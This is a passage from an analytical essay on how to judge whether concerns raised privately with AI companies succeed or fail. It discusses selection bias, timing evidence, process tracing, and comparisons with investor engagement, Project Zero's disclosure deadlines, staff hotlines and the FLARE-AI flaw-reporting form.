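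Having an agreed channel of communication may have been the biggest practical advantage. OpenAI's engineers met the UK institute about once a week, and METR shared a chat channel with Anthropic's staff and could see which of its questions they had answered. Jones complained that people who emailed Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI could not track their reports. A company can ignore such an email without anyone deciding to, but that is much harder when the critic expects an answer at the next meeting.

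The freedom to publish was not always necessary, since no one is known to have threatened OpenAI with publicity over ChatGPT Agent. It probably matters more when a company is reluctant to agree. But OpenAI still did not disclose its danger thresholds after METR had asked for them twice and publicly criticised their absence.

Companies also decide who gets this kind of channel. OpenAI's engineers met with the UK institute every week in the summer of 2025, but that spring Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public could already use it. Companies may not offer a channel to an employee with an unwelcome complaint, or to an outsider such as the artist who wrote to Microsoft for weeks about its image generator.

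## Why the known cases cannot show how often private concerns fail

Outsiders know about Shane Jones's reports to Microsoft because the reports failed and he went to the press. Outsiders know about the flaws that a US government team found in ChatGPT Agent because OpenAI chose to describe how quickly it had fixed them. In both cases, the outcome of raising the concern privately affected whether anyone outside heard about it. A count of known cases therefore reflects what leads people and companies to speak publicly, as well as how companies respond to concerns.

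### Cases chosen by their outcome

A critic who lists concerns that "changed nothing until publication" chooses every case by its outcome. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, the outcome a study is trying to explain. The failure rate on such a list would be 100% whether companies ignored nine private concerns in ten or one in a thousand. The list can show that these failures happen, but not how common they are.

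Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how this method can mislead. Researchers trying to explain rapid growth in developing countries often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled organised labour, and many scholars concluded that such control helps an economy grow. Geddes scored labour repression from 1 to 4 in a much larger set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly on average. She cautioned that such a simple test could not disprove the theory, but the evidence from the five countries no longer supported it.

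In many of the known failures at AI companies, the person who complained had little power and the change would have cost the company money. Both conditions may be just as common among the concerns that companies quietly fixed, so the known failures alone cannot show that either one makes a concern more likely to fail.

The known successes have a similar problem. Nearly all of them came through a channel the company had agreed to, such as METR's reviews or the government institutes' tests. Agreed channels may work better, but their users also tend to publish an account of the results. An engineer who persuades a manager to delay a feature usually publishes nothing, so successes outside agreed channels could be common and still hardly ever become known.

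A collection of failures is still useful. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) discusses critics' complaint that a major study of deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a response, spent hundreds of pages on almost nothing but failures. The paper argues that studies of a single outcome should not all be dismissed, because they can suggest new explanations and rule out some existing ones.

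One good counterexample is enough to reject a rule with no exceptions, even if the case is unrepresentative. For example, Jones gave Microsoft the exact prompts and his private concerns still failed, so it is not true that private concerns fail only when they are vague.

### Two invented examples

Suppose people privately raise 100 concerns with an AI company. It fixes 60 quietly, and the public hears about three of these. It ignores the other 40, and ten of those end up in the press. Outsiders know of 13 cases, ten of which are failures, so they conclude that private concerns fail 77% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

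A second company also receives 100 concerns. It fixes ten and announces all of them. It ignores the other 90, of which five reach the press. Outsiders know of 15 cases, and private concerns failed in a third of them, although the true failure rate is 90%.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after a private approach | 60 | 10 |
| Fixed, and known to the public | 3 | 10 |
| Ignored | 40 | 90 |
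| Ignored, and later published | 10 | 5 |
| Apparent failure rate | 77% | 33% |
| True failure rate | 40% | 90% |

Anyone who compared the two companies on the known cases would therefore prefer the wrong one. Known cases can overstate or understate how often concerns fail, depending on how much more or less likely failures are to become public than successes. At the first company, a quarter of the failures became public but only a twentieth of the successes, so failures were five times as likely to become known. This multiplied the true odds of failure, 40 to 60, by five, giving the 200 to 60, or 10 to 3, that outsiders saw. At the second company, successes were 18 times as likely as failures to become known, which turned true odds of failure of 9 to 1 into apparent odds of 1 to 2.

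Nobody knows this ratio for any AI company, and collecting more cases in the same way would not reveal it. A researcher who found 1,300 cases from companies like the first would still get 77% and would be more confident in that wrong answer.

Measuring how often private concerns fail would require a list of concerns not selected by outcome, such as every report made to one company in one year. Court cases sometimes make part of such a list public, but the side that obtains the records has reason to quote the ones that help its case, as Meta accused New Mexico of doing.

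Even with a complete list, people would disagree about the failure rate, because some concerns don't fit the examples' two categories, fixed and ignored. OpenAI adopted only about half of METR's recommendations on its open-weight model, and it considered reporting the Tumbler Ridge account before deciding against it. Someone who counts partial fixes and refusals after consideration as failures will get a much higher rate than someone who doesn't.

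### Why failures and successes stay hidden

Many failures stay private because of confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation. Outside testers also keep quiet because they need future access, and employees because they still hope to win the argument inside the company. Successes go unreported too. The person who raised the concern has got what they wanted, and announcing it could embarrass the managers who helped. The company may prefer not to tell customers that its product had a fault. Reporters have less reason to write about a problem that somebody has already solved, and the same confidentiality agreements apply whether or not the company listened.

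Companies publicise some successes. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, described the fixes that followed the government institutes' tests. A company that can choose which private exchanges to describe will favour the ones that went well.

Which failures come out also depends on who is complaining. *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008) examined cases from 1999 to 2002 in which Russian companies violated the rules and norms of good corporate governance. It found that an investment fund's lobbying increased British and American press coverage of these violations. Critics of AI companies have made similar efforts. Jones shared his letters with CNBC, and PauseAI organised British lawmakers to sign its complaint about Google. A worried employee with no documents, spare time or press contacts is less likely to get a story published. Determined people with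 good evidence are therefore probably overrepresented in the known cases, which may not be typical even of failures as a whole.

The worst failures may well become public more often than successes, because scandals attract news coverage. But there is little reason to expect either a news story or a company announcement about an ordinary failure, such as a tester's report that nobody acted on.

### How much a quick fix proves

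When a company changed something after publication, the timing is often the main reason to think publicity caused the change. A simple calculation shows how strong this evidence can be.

Suppose a company fixes problems of a certain kind at a steady rate of 10% a month, whether or not anyone publicizes them. It then has about a 2.4% chance of fixing a particular problem in any given week. Suppose instead that publicity leads to a fix within a week 70% of the time. A fix in the week after publication is then about 29 times as likely (70% divided by 2.4%) as it would be if publicity had no effect.

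The probability that publicity caused the fix depends on both this ratio and how plausible that explanation was to begin with. A sceptic who initially gave it a one in five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 29 to 4, or about 88%.

The ratio falls quickly as the gap between publicity and a fix grows. Microsoft disabled some of Unit 8200's services seven weeks after the Guardian's article about the unit. If a company has a 10% chance each month of making a given fix without publicity, it has about a 16% chance of making it within seven weeks. If publicity produces a fix within seven weeks 70% of the time, the ratio is only about 4.5 to 1. The ratio is also lower for things a company changes often. Microsoft said it was continuously adjusting the filters on its image generator. If it fixed half of all bad prompts each month without publicity, the ratio for a fix within a week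 would be only about 5 to 1.

The calculation assumes that a fix was no more likely in that particular week than in any other, which may not hold if a release was already planned. Suppose the company had scheduled an update for that week, with a 90% chance of including the fix. If publicity would produce a fix in 70% of the remaining cases, it would raise the chance to 97%. A fix is then almost equally likely with or without the effect of publicity, so the timing is almost no evidence that publicity caused it. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on dangerous capabilities soon after critics had complained about their absence, but it had already announced that they were coming.

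A new law has a similar effect, because companies tend to make changes shortly before or after it comes into force. The law can also cause the publicity, since reporters write more about a subject when legislators take it up, so a change may follow an article that didn't cause it. Google's fuller safety report for Gemini 3 came after the British lawmakers' letter, but also after new European legal obligations had begun to apply to companies like Google.

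When a lawsuit is filed at the same time as a news report appears, the 29 to 1 figure may be right but support the wrong conclusion. It shows that something that week probably prompted the fix, but not whether the company was responding to the publicity or the lawsuit. The two often coincide because the report is about the lawsuit. Jones's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission raises the same problem, because he sent it on the day CNBC published its report.

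Selection also makes timing less reliable as evidence that publicity caused a fix. Suppose publicity had no effect and companies fixed 10% of outstanding problems each month. They would still fix two or three of every 100 published concerns within a week of publication. Among just eight published concerns, the chance of at least one such fix would be about 18%. Because people remember and retell quick reversals, a coincidence like this could easily become a well-known example.

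Dyck and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in their study of Russian companies. An outrageous violation attracts more coverage and is also more likely to provoke a reaction for other reasons, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of coverage. But the Hermitage Fund deliberately used the press to put pressure on the companies, and its portfolio at the start of the period helped determine which violations the press covered. This allowed the researchers to use differences in coverage that did not come from the seriousness of each violation, and they still found that coverage made a reversal more likely.

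In a blog post about the study, Zingales wrote that one more article in the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal raised the probability of a reversal by five percentage points. That is far below the 70% in the invented example, though it is the effect of an extra article, not the first. He also reported that coverage worked only when the company had violated norms that most of society accepts. If the same is true of AI companies, publicity should work better against a rule that lets chatbots flirt with children than against a broken promise about computing power, which few people outside the field would notice. The cases at Meta and OpenAI fit this, but Russian companies of 25 years ago are only loosely comparable to AI companies.

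### Testing the story inside each case

A claim that one event caused another usually implies that certain steps connected them. For example, if a newspaper's questions led a company to change a rule, someone at the company should have forwarded the questions and someone should have edited the rule. Process tracing tests such a claim by looking for the evidence those steps should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests and illustrates them with a Sherlock Holmes story in which each suspect represents a possible explanation.

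A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible without confirming it or ruling it out. For example, Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after Fortune reported that the card was missing. The timing fits the view that publicity made Google publish sooner, but Google had already said that a report was coming.

A hoop test is a condition that an explanation must meet to remain possible, though meeting it proves little. A cause has to come before its effect, so the protest encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, which began around 20 August 2025, cannot have caused the review that the company announced on 15 August. The Guardian's article of 6 August passes this test, but so do the earlier protests and the investors' letter.

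By contrast, passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only somewhat, since most guilty people are not found holding the gun. Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and said that the questions had prompted the removal. This is hard to explain unless the prospect of publicity mattered. Few companies would admit this, so the lack of a similar statement from Microsoft about its blocked prompts is not good evidence that CNBC's report had no effect.

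A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. Collier notes that a single clue rarely does this, but that an investigator can sometimes get the same result by combining several weaker ones. None of the AI cases meets this standard. OpenAI's decision to release former employees from its nondisparagement clause comes closest, because Sam Altman's earlier offer of individual help makes little sense if a general release was already planned. An internal draft of that release from early May 2024, if one exists, could still overturn the conclusion that publicity prompted it.

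These labels depend on what the investigator assumes. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, a week before a court filing exposed its safety staff's emails. If only published coverage can influence a company, the emails cannot have caused the suspension, because it came first. If Meta acted because it expected the coverage, the timing is at most a straw in the wind.

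Rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive, as Sherry Zaks showed in later work that Collier pointed to in a note added in 2019. Two causes can operate together, or one can be part of another, as with the press reports and the staff anger over OpenAI's exit agreements. Ruling out one explanation therefore does less to establish the other than it did for Holmes, who could rely on there being one killer.

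The four tests and the timing calculation both rest on Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a belief according to how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true and if it were false. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, observes that the tests use this reasoning informally. A smoking gun is a clue that would be very unlikely if the explanation were wrong, and a failed hoop test is an observation that would be nearly impossible if the explanation were right. Most clues in the AI cases fall between these extremes, and people who disagree about a case often disagree about how surprising a clue would be.

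Process tracing can establish what happened in a particular case, but Collier and Mahoney warn that studying individual cases closely does not remove selection bias. Even if researchers proved that publicity caused every change in the known cases, they would still not know what happened to the concerns that nobody outside the companies has heard of.

### Private groundwork

Someone who favours private talks could accept that publicity triggered these changes but argue that it worked only because private talks had prepared the remedy. A company that has to respond within days needs a plan, and the people who complained privately have often already worked one out. Jones had given Microsoft a list of bad prompts three weeks before CNBC's report. If OpenAI's executives are right about their dates, a team had been revising the exit papers for a month. On this view, a very fast response to publicity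 is partly evidence that the earlier private effort achieved something, so that effort should not be counted as a plain failure.

The objection is persuasive about some of the cases, and it matters for anyone thinking of going straight to the press, because a newspaper article can make executives want to act without giving them a way to fix a model or write a workable rule. But it does not hold generally. Google told TIME which outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI offered new wording for its Pentagon contract within three days, although no earlier private complaint is on record in either case. Both remedies were simple enough to need little preparation. Private groundwork probably matters more when the change is technically difficult or when several departments have to agree on it.

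One could test the objection in a particular case by comparing the company's eventual remedy with the earlier private proposals and the published criticism. If the company adopted details that appeared only in the private proposals, somebody had evidently kept them. This test doesn't work for the prompts Microsoft blocked, because Jones gave the same kinds of examples to the company and to CNBC.

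### The threat of publicity

Fear of publicity may also explain some of the private successes. A company that expects a critic to go to the press can fix the problem before that happens, and outsiders then see only a private conversation followed by a fix.

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) made a similar argument about economic sanctions, which many scholars considered ineffective. A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede as soon as another country threatens them. Most successful attempts should therefore end before any sanctions are imposed, and a study that counts only imposed sanctions will miss them. Drezner's analysis of sanctions with economic or regulatory aims strongly supported this.

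If companies behave in the same way, the disputes that reach the newspapers are mostly those in which the company was willing to accept the coverage. Publicity will then look less effective in the published cases than it is, because the threat of coverage has already settled the easier disputes. Meta, for example, changed its chatbots while the Wall Street Journal was still preparing its article, and a count that began on the day of publication would miss those changes.

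The threat of publicity can influence companies even when nobody states it. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases that the US workplace safety regulator began to issue in 2009 about facilities that had broken its rules. The regulator used a cutoff to decide which violations to publicise, which helped Johnson separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the violations themselves. After a press release about one facility, other facilities complied much better with the rules and had fewer injuries. The regulator would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson found evidence that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The anger inside OpenAI over the exit agreements resembles such a reaction.

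The employers in that study had only seen what happened to someone else. An AI company may likewise take a private complaint more seriously because of what happened to OpenAI or Meta, even if the person who complained would never speak to a reporter. This makes it harder to say that any private success owed nothing to publicity. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent quickly with no known threat, but it would have known that a story about hijacked customer accounts would look bad.

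However, if we credited every private success to the threat of publicity, nothing a company did in private could count in its favour. OpenAI, for example, would have wanted to protect its customers' accounts even without that threat. The threat is a better explanation when the company had little else to gain from the change, the critic was free to publish, and the company gave way shortly before a publication date.

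A fairer comparison would need critics who reported similar faults to the same company, some free to publish and others barred from doing so. If the company treated both groups alike, the threat of publicity from the critics themselves would matter little, though a general fear of exposure could still influence the company. METR's reviews come closest to this comparison because METR's freedom to publish has varied between companies and agreements. But the faults it found also varied, and outsiders seldom learn what happened to concerns raised by people who cannot publish at all.

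## Fuller records from shareholder talks, software security and company hotlines

No outsider has a full list of the concerns people have raised privately with an AI company, but such lists exist in other fields. One large investor recorded its private requests to American companies, Google's security researchers record the flaws they report to software makers, and a firm that runs staff hotlines holds the reports employees have submitted. All three lists include failed approaches as well as successful ones, so they give some idea of what usually happens after a private approach.

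### An investor's private requests

*Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) analysed the records of an institutional investor strongly committed to responsible investment. Between 1999 and 2009, the investor approached 613 listed US companies about environmental and social issues or corporate governance (how a company's board and owners control it). Investors usually do this through calls, letters and meetings. The paper grouped repeated contacts into 2,152 sequences and counted a sequence as successful if the company made the change the investor had proposed.

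The investor succeeded 18% of the time, according to Karakaş's summary of the paper, also called *Active Ownership* (2015). Its success rate was 24% on governance and 13% on environmental and social issues. Success usually took two or three contacts, and half of the successes took more than a year.

These figures have some of the same weaknesses as the AI cases. The investor chose which companies to approach, and favoured large, mature ones that were performing poorly. A company that made the requested change may have been planning it already. The investor also kept the records itself, and had some reason to count successes generously. Share prices offer a partial check. Over the year after the first contact, shares in companies that made the change beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1%, while share prices did not react when the investor's requests failed. That difference would be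 odd if the investor had called almost anything a success, though companies that were already improving may have been readier to agree.

Companies that worried about their reputation were more likely to make the changes the investor requested, especially on environmental and social issues, so the possibility of bad publicity may have helped even in private talks. But the study had no similar set of public demands for comparison, so it can't show whether the investor would have done better by going to the press.

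An investor can vote at the annual meeting and sell its shares, but an engineer or outside critic has no such power, so 18% may be too high for most people who approach an AI company. However, an engineer may know much more about the fault than an investor does.

The length of these talks is more useful for judging the AI cases. CNBC reported Shane Jones's complaints roughly three months after he first told Microsoft of a flaw, and the Google DeepMind staff letter leaked after about the same time. Some private approaches that look like failures may only have needed longer. Meta's safety staff argued for most of 2024 before they won a limit on teenagers' access to user-made chatbots, though that is a long time to wait when children are already using the product.

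### Software flaws with a publication date

Security researchers have argued for decades about when to make software flaws public. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and keeps the details secret while the maker prepares a fix, called a patch, so that attackers don't learn about the flaw first. Traditionally, the maker decides how long to take. Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade and found that many patches took more than six months and some never came.

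Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for undiscovered flaws in widely used software, tells the software's maker that it will publish the details of a flaw after 90 days if users still have no patch. If the maker releases a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days so that people can install it. A maker whose patch is nearly ready can get up to 14 extra days. If a maker refuses to fix the flaw, the team publishes the details and its own assessment of the refusal.

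Between February 2015, when the extension became available, and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days. They fixed another 238 during the extension, and Project Zero disclosed the remaining 60 without a patch. The team therefore gives a success rate of 96.9%, but its total leaves out reports that makers refused to act on. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, included them in an earlier count. Of 376 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021, makers had fixed 351, refused to fix 14 and not yet fixed 11. The method behind the 96.9% figure would have left out the 14 refusals, which made up more than half of the unfixed flaws.

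Willis (2025) announced a trial in July in which Project Zero tells the public about each report within about a week of making it. The team publishes the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis mainly wanted to alert companies that build their products on other companies' software and have to pass the patches on to users. The trial also produced a public list of private complaints drawn up before anyone knows how they will turn out, and no such list exists for AI companies.

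Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, as updated on 3 November 2026, lists 107 flaws reported to makers that year. Of the 46 reported at least 90 days earlier, makers had fixed 37 (80%) within 90 days and three others up to 11 days late. The remaining six were still unfixed, and five of them affected Google's own Android or Pixel products, so the team was willing to publicise its own employer's delays. This 80% is a fairer measure than the rate among all 57 fixed flaws, 95% of which were fixed within 90 days, because a flaw fixed in a week joins that group immediately, while one that will take six months is still waiting.

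Makers were slower at the start of the trial. In *Reporting Transparency 2025*, which covers flaws reported from June to December of that year, about a third of the 37 fixes took longer than 90 days, and three took about 200.

These figures do not show how much of the speed is due to the deadline, because every flaw on the list had one. Project Zero says one maker responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled how often it released security updates, but software makers had other reasons to improve over that period, including more attacks on their products.

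Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang made a more direct comparison, using flaws from 2001 to 2003, some of them public and others known only to the maker. They concluded that disclosure speeds up patches, after allowing for differences such as severity. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted their figures and described the curves as contradicting the popular belief that publicity puts pressure on makers. A simple plot could give that impression even if the researchers were right, because someone who has waited months for a patch may publish the flaw out of frustration. The public group can therefore contain many flaws whose makers were already slow.

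A deadline can also help one critic by delaying the response to another. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies have given its reports priority over reports that came without a deadline. If a company has a fixed number of engineers, part of the faster work on flaws with deadlines may come from slower work on the rest. The team argues that more researchers should set deadlines, so that companies have to rank flaws by potential harm and hire enough people to fix them.

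### Which AI concerns resemble a software flaw

A US government team found ordinary security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Jones's prompts were a similar kind of problem. If he had given Microsoft 90 days from his internal post in February 2024, he would have gone to the press in mid-May instead of early March. Microsoft responded quickly to the press report, which suggests that it did not need that long.

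Someone who finds a software flaw can usually test whether the patch stops the attack, but it is often hard to tell when a company has fixed a flaw in an AI model. The company could meet its deadline with a word filter, like the one Microsoft used on some of Jones's prompts, and leave most of the problem in place.

Publishing the details can also be riskier for AI than for ordinary software. Project Zero argues that its disclosures give attackers little help, because turning one into a working attack takes a lot of skill and further research. But anybody could type in a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a biological weapon. For a flaw like that, a sensible deadline would apply to publishing a description of the problem and the company's response, but not the prompt.

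A deadline is much less useful when people disagree about whether there is a fault. Project Zero writes that it rarely disagrees with a software maker about how serious a flaw is. Microsoft's staff and managers disagreed about whether the company should sell cloud services to the Israeli military, which no technical fix could settle. If the staff had set a date for publishing their objections, Microsoft would have had a reason to answer by then, but no better reason to agree with them.

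OpenAI had promised in writing to provide the computing power its researchers wanted, but only insiders could check whether it had delivered, and they could lose their jobs for publishing the numbers. Project Zero's staff can announce a deadline because publishing flaws is part of their job, whereas most employees would break a confidentiality agreement by doing the same.

### Staff reports and later lawsuits

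Many companies pay an outside firm to run their staff hotline. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained data from one of these firms on nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The reports concerned financial reporting, harassment, workplace safety, theft and other issues. The data covered how thoroughly managers reviewed the reports, how long the reviews took and what came of them.

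*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a post by the researchers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes the results of an earlier version based on more than 900 companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more tended to face fewer lawsuits afterwards. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year, and with 6.9% fewer material lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. Heavier use was not associated with more complaints to regulators.

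Stubben and Welch think managers who hear about a problem early can deal with it before somebody sues. That is plausible, but their figures show only a correlation. Companies with busier hotlines were also more profitable, and in a subsample of larger companies, those with weak governance used their hotlines less. A well-run company may both encourage staff to speak up and give people less reason to sue, even if the reports themselves achieve nothing.

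There is also a bias in the other direction, because a company with serious problems should receive more internal reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of the hotline's benefit. Stubben and Welch fairly make this point in their own favour, but nobody knows which bias is larger.

The researchers did not see names or the text of the reports, so they could not judge whether managers were right to dismiss a given complaint. A fall in lawsuits is also weak evidence about concerns that nobody could sue over, which included many of the AI cases. When an employee reports theft, a compliance office can enforce a rule the company already has. But if an employee thinks a lawful product is too dangerous, senior managers have to change their minds, and the people who answer the hotline usually can't make them.

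OpenAI's staff hotline and the reporting channels that California's SB 53 requires should produce records like those Stubben and Welch studied, but outsiders may never see them. Welch pointed out in the Financial Advisor article *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* that investors usually can't get such data about ordinary companies either.

The hotline study suggests that it would often be a mistake to treat a high number of reports as a bad sign. Readers would be tempted to do so if AI companies published the number they received, and that would give managers a reason to discourage reports. The share of reports that led to a change, and the time each took, would be harder to misread, as long as someone outside the company could check what it had counted as a change.

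### A common form for AI flaws

People who find faults in AI systems have no single place to report them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and only eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form used by MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Longpre and other researchers had already complained in 2025 that these systems did not work together.

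As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues propose a shared form, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required fields, and the first answers determine which further questions appear. The reporter can then send the same report to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases at once, or download it and send it privately. They developed the form with organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts. Reporters wanted a short form, while companies wanted details such as the exact model version and whether the reporter had used it through a website or another company's product.

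Such a form might have helped Jones, because a single submission could have reached both Microsoft and OpenAI, though it could not have made either company reply.

The form accepts any flaw, which Longpre and colleagues define broadly enough to include behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Governments have started to require reports of incidents, meaning events that have already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A register of incidents would leave out most flaws that a company fixed in time after a private warning, so it would make private warnings look less effective than they are.

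If people who report problems to an AI company also send copies to an independent database, someone outside the company will have a dated record of each complaint. That would be an improvement, but the database would also need to record what the company did, and people may send copies only when they expect trouble. The operators could follow Project Zero's practice of publishing the developer, the product and the date within a week, then add the outcome later. Outsiders could then calculate each company's success rate, as they now can for software makers.

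Willis defends early notices partly by arguing that the mere existence of a software flaw should not surprise or alarm anyone. But a notice that an employee had complained about a military contract would be news in itself, and might let managers work out who had complained. FLARE-AI and similar systems will therefore probably record mostly technical faults, which AI companies already seem most willing to fix in private.
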